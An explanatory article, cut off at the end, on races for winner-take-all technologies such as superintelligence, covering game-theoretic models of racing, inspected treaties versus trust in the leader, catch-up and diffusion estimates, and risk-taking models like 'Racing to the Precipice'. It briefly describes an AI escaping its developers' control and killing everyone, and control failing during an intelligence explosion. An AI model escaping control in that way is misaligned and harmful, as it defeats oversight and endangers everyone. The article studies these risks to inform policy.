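# Races for winner-take-all technologies: can inspected treaties or trust in the leader make them stable?

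## What is a winner-take-all technology race?

A winner-take-all technology is one whose first developer gains most or all of what is at stake. If several states or companies believe they could soon develop such a technology, each has a reason to do so before the others, and they are in a winner-take-all race. Writers on the subject have mostly considered molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical manufacture of goods atom by atom, and artificial intelligence, above all superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Nanotechnology attracted most of the attention in the 1980s and 1990s. The usual historical comparison is with the atomic bomb, which only the United States had from 1945 to 1949.

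The prize in such a race is power over everyone else. The standard term for it, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as a lead in technology and other means large enough for its holder to dominate the whole world. Superior strength alone is not enough. As Mateusz points out in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed in both wars. A country with a decisive advantage might also choose not to use it. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or at least the means to get one, during its nuclear monopoly. It did not use that position to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

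In an ordinary arms race, each side builds up weapons, and the side with fewer or older ones can still deter an attack. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but the American head start no longer mattered much once the Soviets had enough bombs to destroy American cities. Shulman and Armstrong (2011), in an abstract on AI arms races, similarly argued that a state slightly behind in military drones can use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter a state that is ahead. In a winner-take-all race, older weapons would no longer protect the side that came second.

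Strategists call an arms race unstable if surging ahead of a competitor can bring a significant advantage, as Gubrud (1997) put it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. It is stable if the competitor will simply match any extra effort and the balance of power does not depend much on who is slightly in front. Gubrud's example of instability was a weapons industry that runs on self-copying machines, which he thought might need as little as fifteen minutes to make a copy. The stock would then double every fifteen minutes until matter and energy ran short. During that growth, a side that started fifteen minutes late would have half its rival's force, and one that started an hour late would have a sixteenth. Gubrud thought an imbalance of a few to one might already be enough for a successful first strike.

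The belief that a technology is winner-take-all can start a race even if the belief is false, and even if there is no real competitor. The Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb because they wrongly thought Germany might be close to one. Bostrom accordingly defines a race dynamic by one project's fear that another will overtake it. Gubrud doubted that any nation would ever get far enough ahead in nanotechnology to disarm the rest, but he expected an arms race anyway because each nation would fear that another might. Experts still dispute whether a short lead in AI would become decisive, but governments may act before the experts agree.

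### Racing and holding back as games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes the racers' problem compactly. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices (one for each party) from which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Such an equilibrium tends to persist, even if it is bad for everyone in it.

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to race for a technology or hold back. In each cell of the table below, the left number is the outcome's value to A and the right number is its value to B.

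| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 1, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 1 | 5, 5 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back too and 12 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 5 by racing. So A should race whatever B does, and since B faces the same payoffs, both race and get 5 each, although each would have got 10 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, each tempted to testify against the other, to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

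Suppose only one payoff changes, so that racing against a rival that holds back is worth 8 instead of 12. This could be because racing carries a fair chance of disaster even for a state that races alone.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 1, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 1 | 5, 5 |

This is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game or a stag hunt. The last name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. The payoffs are those in Wikipedia's *Stag hunt*, with holding back in place of hunting the stag and racing in place of hunting the hare. The game now has two equilibria, both sides holding back and both racing, because in either case neither side gains by switching alone.

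Which equilibrium the two states reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 9*p*, to A, and racing is worth 8*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + 3*p*. A does better by holding back only when *p* is greater than two-thirds. A state that thinks its rival is at most 50% likely to hold back will therefore race, even though it would much prefer that neither did. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better at every value of *p*, and even a state certain of its rival's restraint would gain 2 by racing.

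Reassurance may therefore be enough in a trust dilemma, but a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, for instance by penalizing racing. Much of the disagreement about AI races comes down to whether the number in that cell is closer to 12 or to 8.

### How the idea developed

The modern form of the worry goes back to the American engineer K. Eric Drexler (1986). In *Engines of Creation*, he described assemblers, molecular machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. He warned that the first state with assemblers could create a decisive military force at unprecedented speed, and he treated advanced AI as a breakthrough of the same kind.

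Some people in the American defence world took the prospect seriously. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 1995 that military uses of molecular manufacturing had more potential than nuclear weapons to change the balance of power. Petersen and Egan quoted him alongside long passages from Gubrud in *Small Security*, a 2002 paper from the US National Defense University. Gubrud had added an analysis of stability, in which he argued that an armed peace between roughly equal powers with nanotechnology would not last. He also saw that the argument did not depend on assemblers, because a fully automated military industry directed by advanced AI would raise most of the same problems, though more slowly.

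That observation mattered later, because the original assembler lost its central place. According to the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in 2004 that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not require microscopic machines that copy themselves. Meanwhile, the discussion of races moved to AI. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) addressed the common claim that AI regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete. Proponents sometimes cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation as support, and Shulman set out considerations that make the AI case different.

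Two years later Shulman and Armstrong described how an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and so speed up the design of their own successors, might turn a small lead in AI into a large one. A rival that trailed by only months might then be many generations of technology behind. They also raised the concern that haste could cause a catastrophe for everyone, and sketched a mathematical model of the tradeoff between speed and risk. Bostrom's 2014 book combined these ideas and gave the field much of its vocabulary.

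Bostrom meant the race dynamic as a warning. Mateusz recounts that since 2024 people have also used it to argue for racing, on the grounds that if someone is going to gain a decisive advantage, it should be the United States.

### The dangers and the proposed remedies

The literature keeps returning to three dangers: accident, war, and domination by the winner.

Racing makes accidents more likely because precautions take time, and a racer that takes them may lose. The accident that most worries writers on AI is a system that escapes its makers' control and, at worst, kills everyone. Shulman and Armstrong contrast this with the nuclear case. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, considered whether a test might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, but their calculations suggested this was extremely unlikely. The main danger of nuclear weapons lay in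 their use, whereas a good part of the danger from AI would come during development. Every country would face that danger, but only one would get the benefits of being first.

War could start if the follower, the nearest rival behind the leader, expects to lose everything and attacks while it still can. Bostrom adds that a leader who anticipates this may strike first. Domination could happen even if the winner completes the technology safely and fights nobody, since it could then rule the rest of the world for good. Shulman and Armstrong mention permanent totalitarianism as one possibility.

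A measure that reduces one of these dangers can increase another. A leader far ahead has time to be careful, which makes an accident less likely, but a long lead also makes domination more likely and gives the follower more reason to attack. The ideal size of the lead therefore depends on which danger one fears most. Bostrom attributes most of the expected harm from competition to neglected precautions and ranks battle second.

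Proposals to stabilise such a race are mainly of two kinds. One is an inspected treaty, an agreement to limit the technology in which each side can check the other's compliance. Gubrud favoured this approach. States would let their treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on their territory, which he thought would be much easier to arrange in peacetime than during an arms race.

The alternative is to rely on the leader's good motives. The followers do not need to stop the leader if they have sound reasons to think it will develop the technology carefully and will not use it against them. Drexler's hope that democracies would stay ahead is an example of this approach. Bostrom's proposed norm that superintelligence should serve all of humanity also depends on the leader's motives, as long as nobody can force the leader to follow it.

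Under an inspected treaty, inspectors check factories, materials, computers and the movements of staff. Even bitter enemies can sign one, because the other government's motives hardly matter as long as forbidden work leaves traces and inspectors find them early enough for someone to act. Trust in the leader does depend on motives, which outsiders have to infer from its conduct, institutions and promises. Before the leader wins, a patient deceiver might behave exactly as an honest leader would. The inference also has to hold for whoever is in office after the victory, when the leader no longer needs anyone's good opinion.

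Inspection and good motives change different payoffs in the two tables. Inspection lowers the reward for cheating, because a state caught early ends up in an open race worth 5 instead of alone in front with 12. In the trust dilemma, inspection can also raise each state's confidence that its rival will hold back to the two-thirds threshold. Good motives raise the payoff of 1 that a state gets when it holds back and loses. If A believes that a victorious B would treat it well enough to make that outcome worth 6, A does better to hold back even when it is certain that B is racing, since racing would be worth only 5.

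In practice, inspection also requires some trust. *The politics of verification* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 1985) treats both the adequacy of inspection and trust between treaty parties as political or subjective matters, on which groups with different interests will disagree. No inspectorate catches everything, so a government has to decide how much undetected cheating it could survive, and that depends partly on what it thinks the other side is trying to do.

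## Would the first developer really gain everything?

Inspection is expensive and intrusive, and trusting a leader is risky, so neither is worth much trouble unless coming second would be a disaster. If the second country to build superintelligence would be worse off for only a few years, as the Soviet Union was from 1945 to 1949, the contest is an ordinary arms race and deterrence can mostly keep it stable. The assumption that the first developer gains everything also determines two of the numbers in the earlier tables: what a state gains by racing alone, and how little it keeps if it holds back and loses.

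### How months could become years

The standard argument that the first developer would gain everything is Shulman and Armstrong's, which is based on the intelligence explosion. It concerns the speed of research more than any particular weapon. The state whose research takes off first advances at the new speed for some months while its rivals continue at the old one.

Suppose the follower is six months behind when the leader's research speeds up tenfold. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has spent six months making progress that would have taken five years at the old speed. If the follower's research then speeds up tenfold too, the follower remains six months behind, but the gap is still worth five years of progress at the old speed. With a twofold speed-up, the gap would be worth only one year, so the argument depends heavily on the size of the speed-up.

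The leader would still have to turn such a gap into power. Shulman and Armstrong think a lead of many technological generations is much more likely to let a state safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals than a lead of one generation.

The dates of the first nuclear tests are one guide to whether a government could stay months or years ahead. The United States tested a bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The intervals were four, three, eight and four years, even though Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project and British scientists had worked on it. If research ran ten times faster than normal, a four-year lead would equal forty years of progress at the normal speed.

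These dates support only part of the argument, because the American monopoly did not bring world domination. Restraint was one reason, but keeping the monopoly would also have taken a lot of resources and many lives. Shulman and Armstrong expect that keeping a monopoly after an intelligence explosion would take far fewer of both. An atomic bomb does not speed up research into the next weapon, so the American lead did not grow by itself. The Industrial Revolution, which they also proposed to examine for its effect on military power, may be a closer parallel, since industrial growth built on itself.

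### Would anyone get that far ahead?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, distinguish two ways AI might give its owner a decisive advantage. There might be a threshold level of capability that defeats every lower level, even the one just below it. Or the advantage might depend only on the gap between rivals, so that an AI at level 30 could dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. They find the second plausible, and it is close to what Shulman and Armstrong assumed. The disagreement is over whether anyone could reach level 30 while a serious rival was still at level 15.

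Gubrud's doubts about such a lead in nanotechnology were partly about cost. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* he argued that the cost of a breakthrough rises steeply the earlier a country wants it. A crash programme might buy a lead of a few years at enormous expense, but countries that could not afford one would soon follow. Without an obvious threat, governments would probably not pay for one, and the industry would develop in several countries at once. A country that did get ahead would have "at most a few years" to decide whether to stop rivals from emerging.

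That is less reassuring if research speeds up, because at ten times the ordinary pace a few years would bring decades of progress. Gubrud's argument about costs is therefore a better objection to the idea that one country will reach the takeoff point years early than to the idea that a few months' lead would be enough.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add reasons why a follower in AI might stay close to the leader. If each advance at the frontier takes more computing power and data than the last, catching up is easier than pushing ahead. A follower can steal the leader's model by copying the file that contains its weights, the numbers set during training. AI companies are at about level two or three on a common five-point security scale, where level five can withstand the best-resourced state attackers, and they could not reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes. A thief would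 still need the skill to run the stolen model and improve on it. A follower might also sabotage the leader's data centres.

They also object that a state has a decisive advantage only if it controls the AI that provides it. Control is most likely to fail during an intelligence explosion, and if it does, no country wins. This risk makes finishing first less valuable, but it does little to reassure a follower, who may be no better off under a runaway AI than under a dominant rival.

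They consider none of these points conclusive. AI may help companies protect their models from theft. Algorithms could also keep getting more efficient even if extra data and computing power bring diminishing returns, and each system could then design a still more efficient successor.

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table of payoffs, these doubts reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as the value of mutual restraint. A state gets 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, a state still does better by racing unless it is certain that its rival will hold back, because the two choices are equal if the rival holds back and racing is better if the rival races. If a state were two-thirds confident of its rival's restraint, the value of racing alone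 would have to fall to 2.5 before the state became indifferent between racing and holding back. The two researchers warn against reading much into the exact figures, but a modest doubt about the prize is not enough to make a state hold back if it is unsure that its rival will.

### Would nuclear weapons still protect the loser?

Even a follower many years behind in technology might be safe if it has nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon makes this case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He applies the argument both to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and to superintelligence.

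Fearon's main example is North Korea. It has less than half the population of South Korea and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with either of theirs. Before 1945, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a great power unless it had a strong ally. Its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, although the United States has thousands more. Fearon concludes that even a country made vastly richer by AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

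To change this, the leader would need either a nearly perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed the rival's weapons before the rival could use them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. That involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. If an attack required a thousand independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, the attack would succeed only about 37% of the time. The defender could lower the odds further with decoys.

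Missile defence has a different weakness, since a bomb can be delivered without a missile. A threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's territory or hide them on the seabed nearby. Fearon notes that Russian worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. States can guard against cyberattacks by cutting their nuclear command systems off from outside networks more rigorously than they do now. A cyberattack that got through would probably disable the weapons only for a time, so the leader would have to follow it with physical strikes or overthrow the other state's government.

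Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. He also accepts that the first developer might gain a good deal short of conquest. It could fight better over territory that its rival does not consider vital. If it could also disable the rival's military communications while protecting its own, it might have a large advantage in conventional war for a while.

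One objection, based on Shulman and Armstrong's argument, is that a state might not have time to build decoys, hide weapons and secure its networks. But Fearon points out that the leader needs time to build things too. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until there are factories to make the drones and forces that know how to use them. Suppose a new weapon normally takes three years of research and two years of construction and testing. If research becomes ten times faster and nothing else changes, the weapon takes 2.3 years instead of five, so the leader's arsenal would improve only a little more than twice as fast.

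Much therefore depends on whether AI would speed up manufacturing as well as research. The self-copying factories that Gubrud imagined would remove most of the delay in building weapons. He expected nuclear weapons to remain a strong deterrent until nanotechnology was highly refined, but thought they would eventually become vulnerable to new forms of attack. Software needs no factory, and Mitre (2025), in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, imagined a company whose next model could do the work of a million programmers, all as good as the top 1% of humans. He thought this could significantly disrupt the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace.

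Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, a leader may wrongly think a rival is about to neutralise his nuclear forces. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that such a leader may behave as though it were true. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that participants in workshops at the research organisation RAND concluded that even modest improvements in tracking enemy missiles could make a state feel substantially less secure.

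Fearon makes a good case that AI would not quickly let one nuclear power conquer another. His case is weaker for countries without nuclear weapons, and it depends on nuclear powers noticing the danger early enough to adapt.

### How long does a lead last?

The head start also has to last long enough to matter. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models how many months a follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped today. The paper distinguishes this catch-up time from the raw lead, which is how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now.

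A follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means copying, buying, learning or stealing what the leader has already done. In the simple version of the model, its own research adds a fixed amount of progress each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. Call that share *d*, and let *u* be the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader halts. Then, with ln for the natural logarithm:

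catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *d*

If the follower was keeping pace until the halt, the leader's raw lead in months is *u* / (*d*(1 + *u*)). Suppose diffusion closes 13.3% of the gap each month (*d* = 0.133) and initially contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research (*u* = 3.9). The raw lead is then six months, but the catch-up time is twelve. The table shows the gap closing from an initial 100 points.

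| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

At first the follower gains 16.7 points a month, fast enough to close the gap in six months, but its progress slows as it catches up because there is less left to copy. By the end it has only its own slow research. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

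Gan took the six-month raw lead and the twelve-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated how much diffusion they imply. Both figures are judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. With a twelve-month catch-up time, 94% of the follower's progress would come from diffusion if the raw lead were four months, and 58% if it were eight. In a fuller version of the model, where computing power grows and better AI speeds up research, a follower with as much computing power as the leader closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months.

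A follower that catches up with the leader may still lose, because once it passes the leader it has nobody to copy. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research then runs at about 13% of the leader's pace at the same level of capability. Even if the leader pauses for three years, it still finishes first after resuming.

The simple model also applies to a leader that speeds up instead of stopping, the case Shulman and Armstrong had in mind. Suppose the same follower is six months behind when the leader's research becomes ten times faster. Without diffusion, the gap after six months is worth five years of ordinary progress. If diffusion continues to close 13.3% of the gap each month, it is worth about 3.6 years. The follower learns more each month because there is more to learn, but the gap still grows because the leader's lead increases by more than diffusion closes.

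That figure assumes the follower could keep closing the same share of a much larger gap. A leader would have strong reasons to keep its work secret during an intelligence explosion, which would reduce diffusion. Theft could have the opposite effect, since a follower that stole the leader's latest model would close most of the gap at once.

### How large are the leads in AI today?

No public data show how far ahead the leading AI companies are with their unreleased models. But researchers can measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed models, which companies sell access to without releasing the weights. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this lag is also a rough guide to China's position.

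Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its developer released the weights a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If diffusion contributed as much to Kimi's progress as it does in Gan's six-month example, a 93-day lead would take about six months to close.

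Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the leading models vary with the test. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the best open-weight model trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity, a skill with direct military uses. For general ability, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months in the first part of the year. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a cyber lag of four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

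Public tests may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions.

There is hardly any gap between the leading American companies. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's general index, and that Google was closer to the front than it had been since February. A race between companies would therefore start almost level, while in a race between the United States and China, one side might start several months ahead.

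China's lag is small given how much less computing power it has. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Such a small lag despite this gap fits Gan's picture of a follower that relies heavily on diffusion, although it does not prove it.

One form of diffusion is distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. A Reuters investigation, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), found that the practice had spread from Chinese universities into industry. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve a model from the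 Chinese company Alibaba. They could then reuse the answers without paying for the American model again.

Observers disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

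Distillation also requires access to the stronger model. Today's leaders sell that access to millions of customers, which helps rivals stay within months of them. A leader that kept its best model for its own research would cut off distillation, and comparisons of public models would not show the lead it gained.

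## Why do racers take risks that endanger all of them?

Skipping precautions helps a developer finish first, but a disaster would hurt it along with everyone else, so it is not obvious how much risk a self-interested racer would take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out an answer in *Racing to the Precipice*, using a fuller version of the model Shulman and Armstrong sketched two years earlier.

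### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

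A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds safely, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e*, called enmity, is how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. A team with *e* = 0 does not care whose AI succeeds, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The larger µ is, the more ability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. That seldom makes up for a difference in ability if µ is 10, but if µ is 0.5, even the least capable team could beat the most capable one by taking no precautions while the other took them all.

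Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium in safety levels. They imagine the teams reaching it in small steps, as each trims its precautions a little in response to the others.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. The teams are then all in the same position, so they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

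Now let one team lower its safety level by a tiny amount ε. This has two effects on its expected payoff:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so it gains ε*se*/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work by ε. It loses ε/*n*.

At equilibrium, the gain equals the loss and *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ is larger than *en*, the teams take full precautions and *s* is 1.

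If two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) with µ = 1 both start with full precautions, a team that lowers *s* by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 to it. The added risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff by only 0.005, because it would have won just half the time anyway. Both teams therefore cut precautions, which makes winning less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. They stop at *s* = 0.5, where the gain from a further cut would equal the loss. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team has an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept full precautions.

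### When teams know more

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1. Weaker teams take more risk, because a team that is unlikely to win gives up little by making its victory less safe. The most capable team still wins, since safety rises more slowly than capability. With two bitter rivals, for example, each team's safety level is half its capability. If µ is 2, the better team has an average capability of 4/3 and so an average safety level of 2/3, which leaves a one-in-three chance of disaster.

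If every team's capability is public, only the capability gap between the best team and the runner-up, Δ, matters. The best team wins by choosing the highest safety level, *s*, at which the runner-up would not gain by overtaking it, which is Δ/*e*. For example, if Δ is 0.3 and *e* is 0.5, the leader chooses *s* = 0.6. The runner-up can then expect a payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it lets the leader win. To overtake, it would have to reduce its own safety level below 0.3, and its expected payoff would fall below 0.3 too. If the leader raised *s* to 0.7, the runner-up could overtake with a safety level just under 0.4 and expect a payoff just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.35 it would get by losing.

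Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might hand out gives the overall risk.

| What teams know | Safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*), or 0 if µ ≥ *en* |
| Their own | *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − µ*n*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if µ < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* for the best team | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), plus (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) if µ > *e* |

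A few cases show how much the answer can vary:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | µ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

### Enmity and the size of the disaster

Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model, because a team has less to gain from beating a rival if it minds that rival's success less. When capabilities are public, halving enmity cuts the risk from 67% to 42% (first and last rows of the table). Armstrong and his co-authors suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

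Enmity also depends on how bad the disaster would be, since the model measures every payoff on a scale from disaster to victory. Suppose a team values its own success at 10, a rival's at 5 and a disaster at 0. Losing to the rival loses it 5 out of 10, so its enmity is 0.5. If the disaster were worth −40, the same loss would be 5 out of 50 and enmity would be 0.1. The teams would then take more care, and with two teams, µ = 1 and public capabilities, the risk of disaster would drop from 42% to about 10%.

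*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the race to AGI. In its model, a shared catastrophe cancels out when a racer compares going first with going second, so even a huge one does not deter racers. Similarly, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when many firms compete, each may keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for it. As Dziuda explained to her university's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), a firm that stays out still suffers the catastrophe if a rival causes one, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

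The disagreement is about how much of the danger a racer controls. In the Armstrong model, the winner's precautions determine the whole risk, so the prospect of a worse disaster gives a team that might win good reason to be more careful. A team has much less reason to be careful if it expects its rivals to cause the disaster whatever it does.

### More teams

With more teams, each is less likely to win. If nobody knows anyone's capability, this gives each team less reason to be careful, because it will rarely suffer the consequences of its own unsafe victory. With µ = 2, going from two bitter rivals to five raises the risk from 0% to 60%. If capabilities are public, more teams mean a closer runner-up. The average gap between the best two is µ/(*n* + 1), which falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

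Adding teams lowers the risk in one case, when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 2, the risk is 44% with five teams and 19% with two. Five teams become safer than two once µ exceeds about 3.8, and at µ = 5 the risk is about 1% with five teams and 3% with two. Armstrong and his co-authors still favour mergers in most situations. Splitting teams up would help only in special cases, and the new teams would have to be kept from knowing one another's capabilities.

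Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that more competitors make a race more dangerous, in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spreading the industry's resources over more firms moves a larger share to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra on safety. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition may also lead firms to delay a release so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments.

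### Why knowledge can be dangerous

Surprisingly, knowing how far each team has got usually makes the race more dangerous. Teams that know nothing are always at least as safe as the others in the table, because they cannot tell whether they are weak enough to need a gamble or close enough to a rival for a small cut in safety to decide the race. This weakens the case for inspected treaties, since inspectors reveal each side's progress.

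Public knowledge can be safer or riskier than private knowledge, depending on enmity and µ. With two teams and an enmity (*e*) of 0.5, public knowledge is safer until µ reaches about 1.67. At µ = 3, the risk is 16% with public knowledge and 8% with private knowledge.

When teams know only their own capabilities, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/µⁿ as µ grows. When capabilities are public, the winner is reckless if the runner-up is close behind, and the chance of that falls only as 1/µ. So when µ is high, the race is safer if teams don't know each other's capabilities.

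At low µ, nearly every team is weak by this measure. With private knowledge, they all cut precautions without knowing whether their rivals are weaker still. With public knowledge, a runner-up that is not very hostile will let the leader win even if the gap is small, so the leader can be careful. This matters most when teams are barely hostile to each other. If *e* is 0.1 and µ is 1, the risk is about 39% with private knowledge and 10% with public knowledge.

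The claim that teams are better off not knowing their *own* progress is more doubtful. In the model, a team that learns its capability learns only how likely it is to win. Leaders of a real laboratory might also see that their next system could be dangerous, and take more care out of fear.

The public case is more worrying for today's American AI companies, which score almost the same on public tests. A team with a lead of 0.1 over a rival and enmity of 0.5 can maintain a safety level of only 0.2. But nobody has worked out what a lead of 0.1 would mean in months or benchmark points, so these percentages are useful for comparing situations but not for forecasting.

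### How much luck is involved

The highest score always wins in the Armstrong model, even if it is higher by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They studied two states and wrote *k* for a state's capability minus its safety level. State 1 wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 62% if it is 5 and 88% if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches the original model.

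More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous. Emery-Xu and his co-authors ran their main comparison with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, values at which the original formulas give a 49% chance of disaster with either kind of knowledge. When they let luck affect the outcome, private knowledge was riskier when decisiveness (*m*) was below about 6, and public knowledge was riskier above that. Complete ignorance was still at least as safe as private knowledge at every level of decisiveness.

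In this model, public knowledge of capabilities leads states to compete less if they are far apart, but to cut precautions to get ahead if they are close. The second effect depends heavily on decisiveness, meaning how far capability rather than luck determines the winner. As luck begins to matter more, evenly matched states soon become more careful, because a small advantage no longer settles the race. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, because the average gap between them is wide enough that a little luck hardly changes who wins.

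Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate this with four cases from the Cold War:

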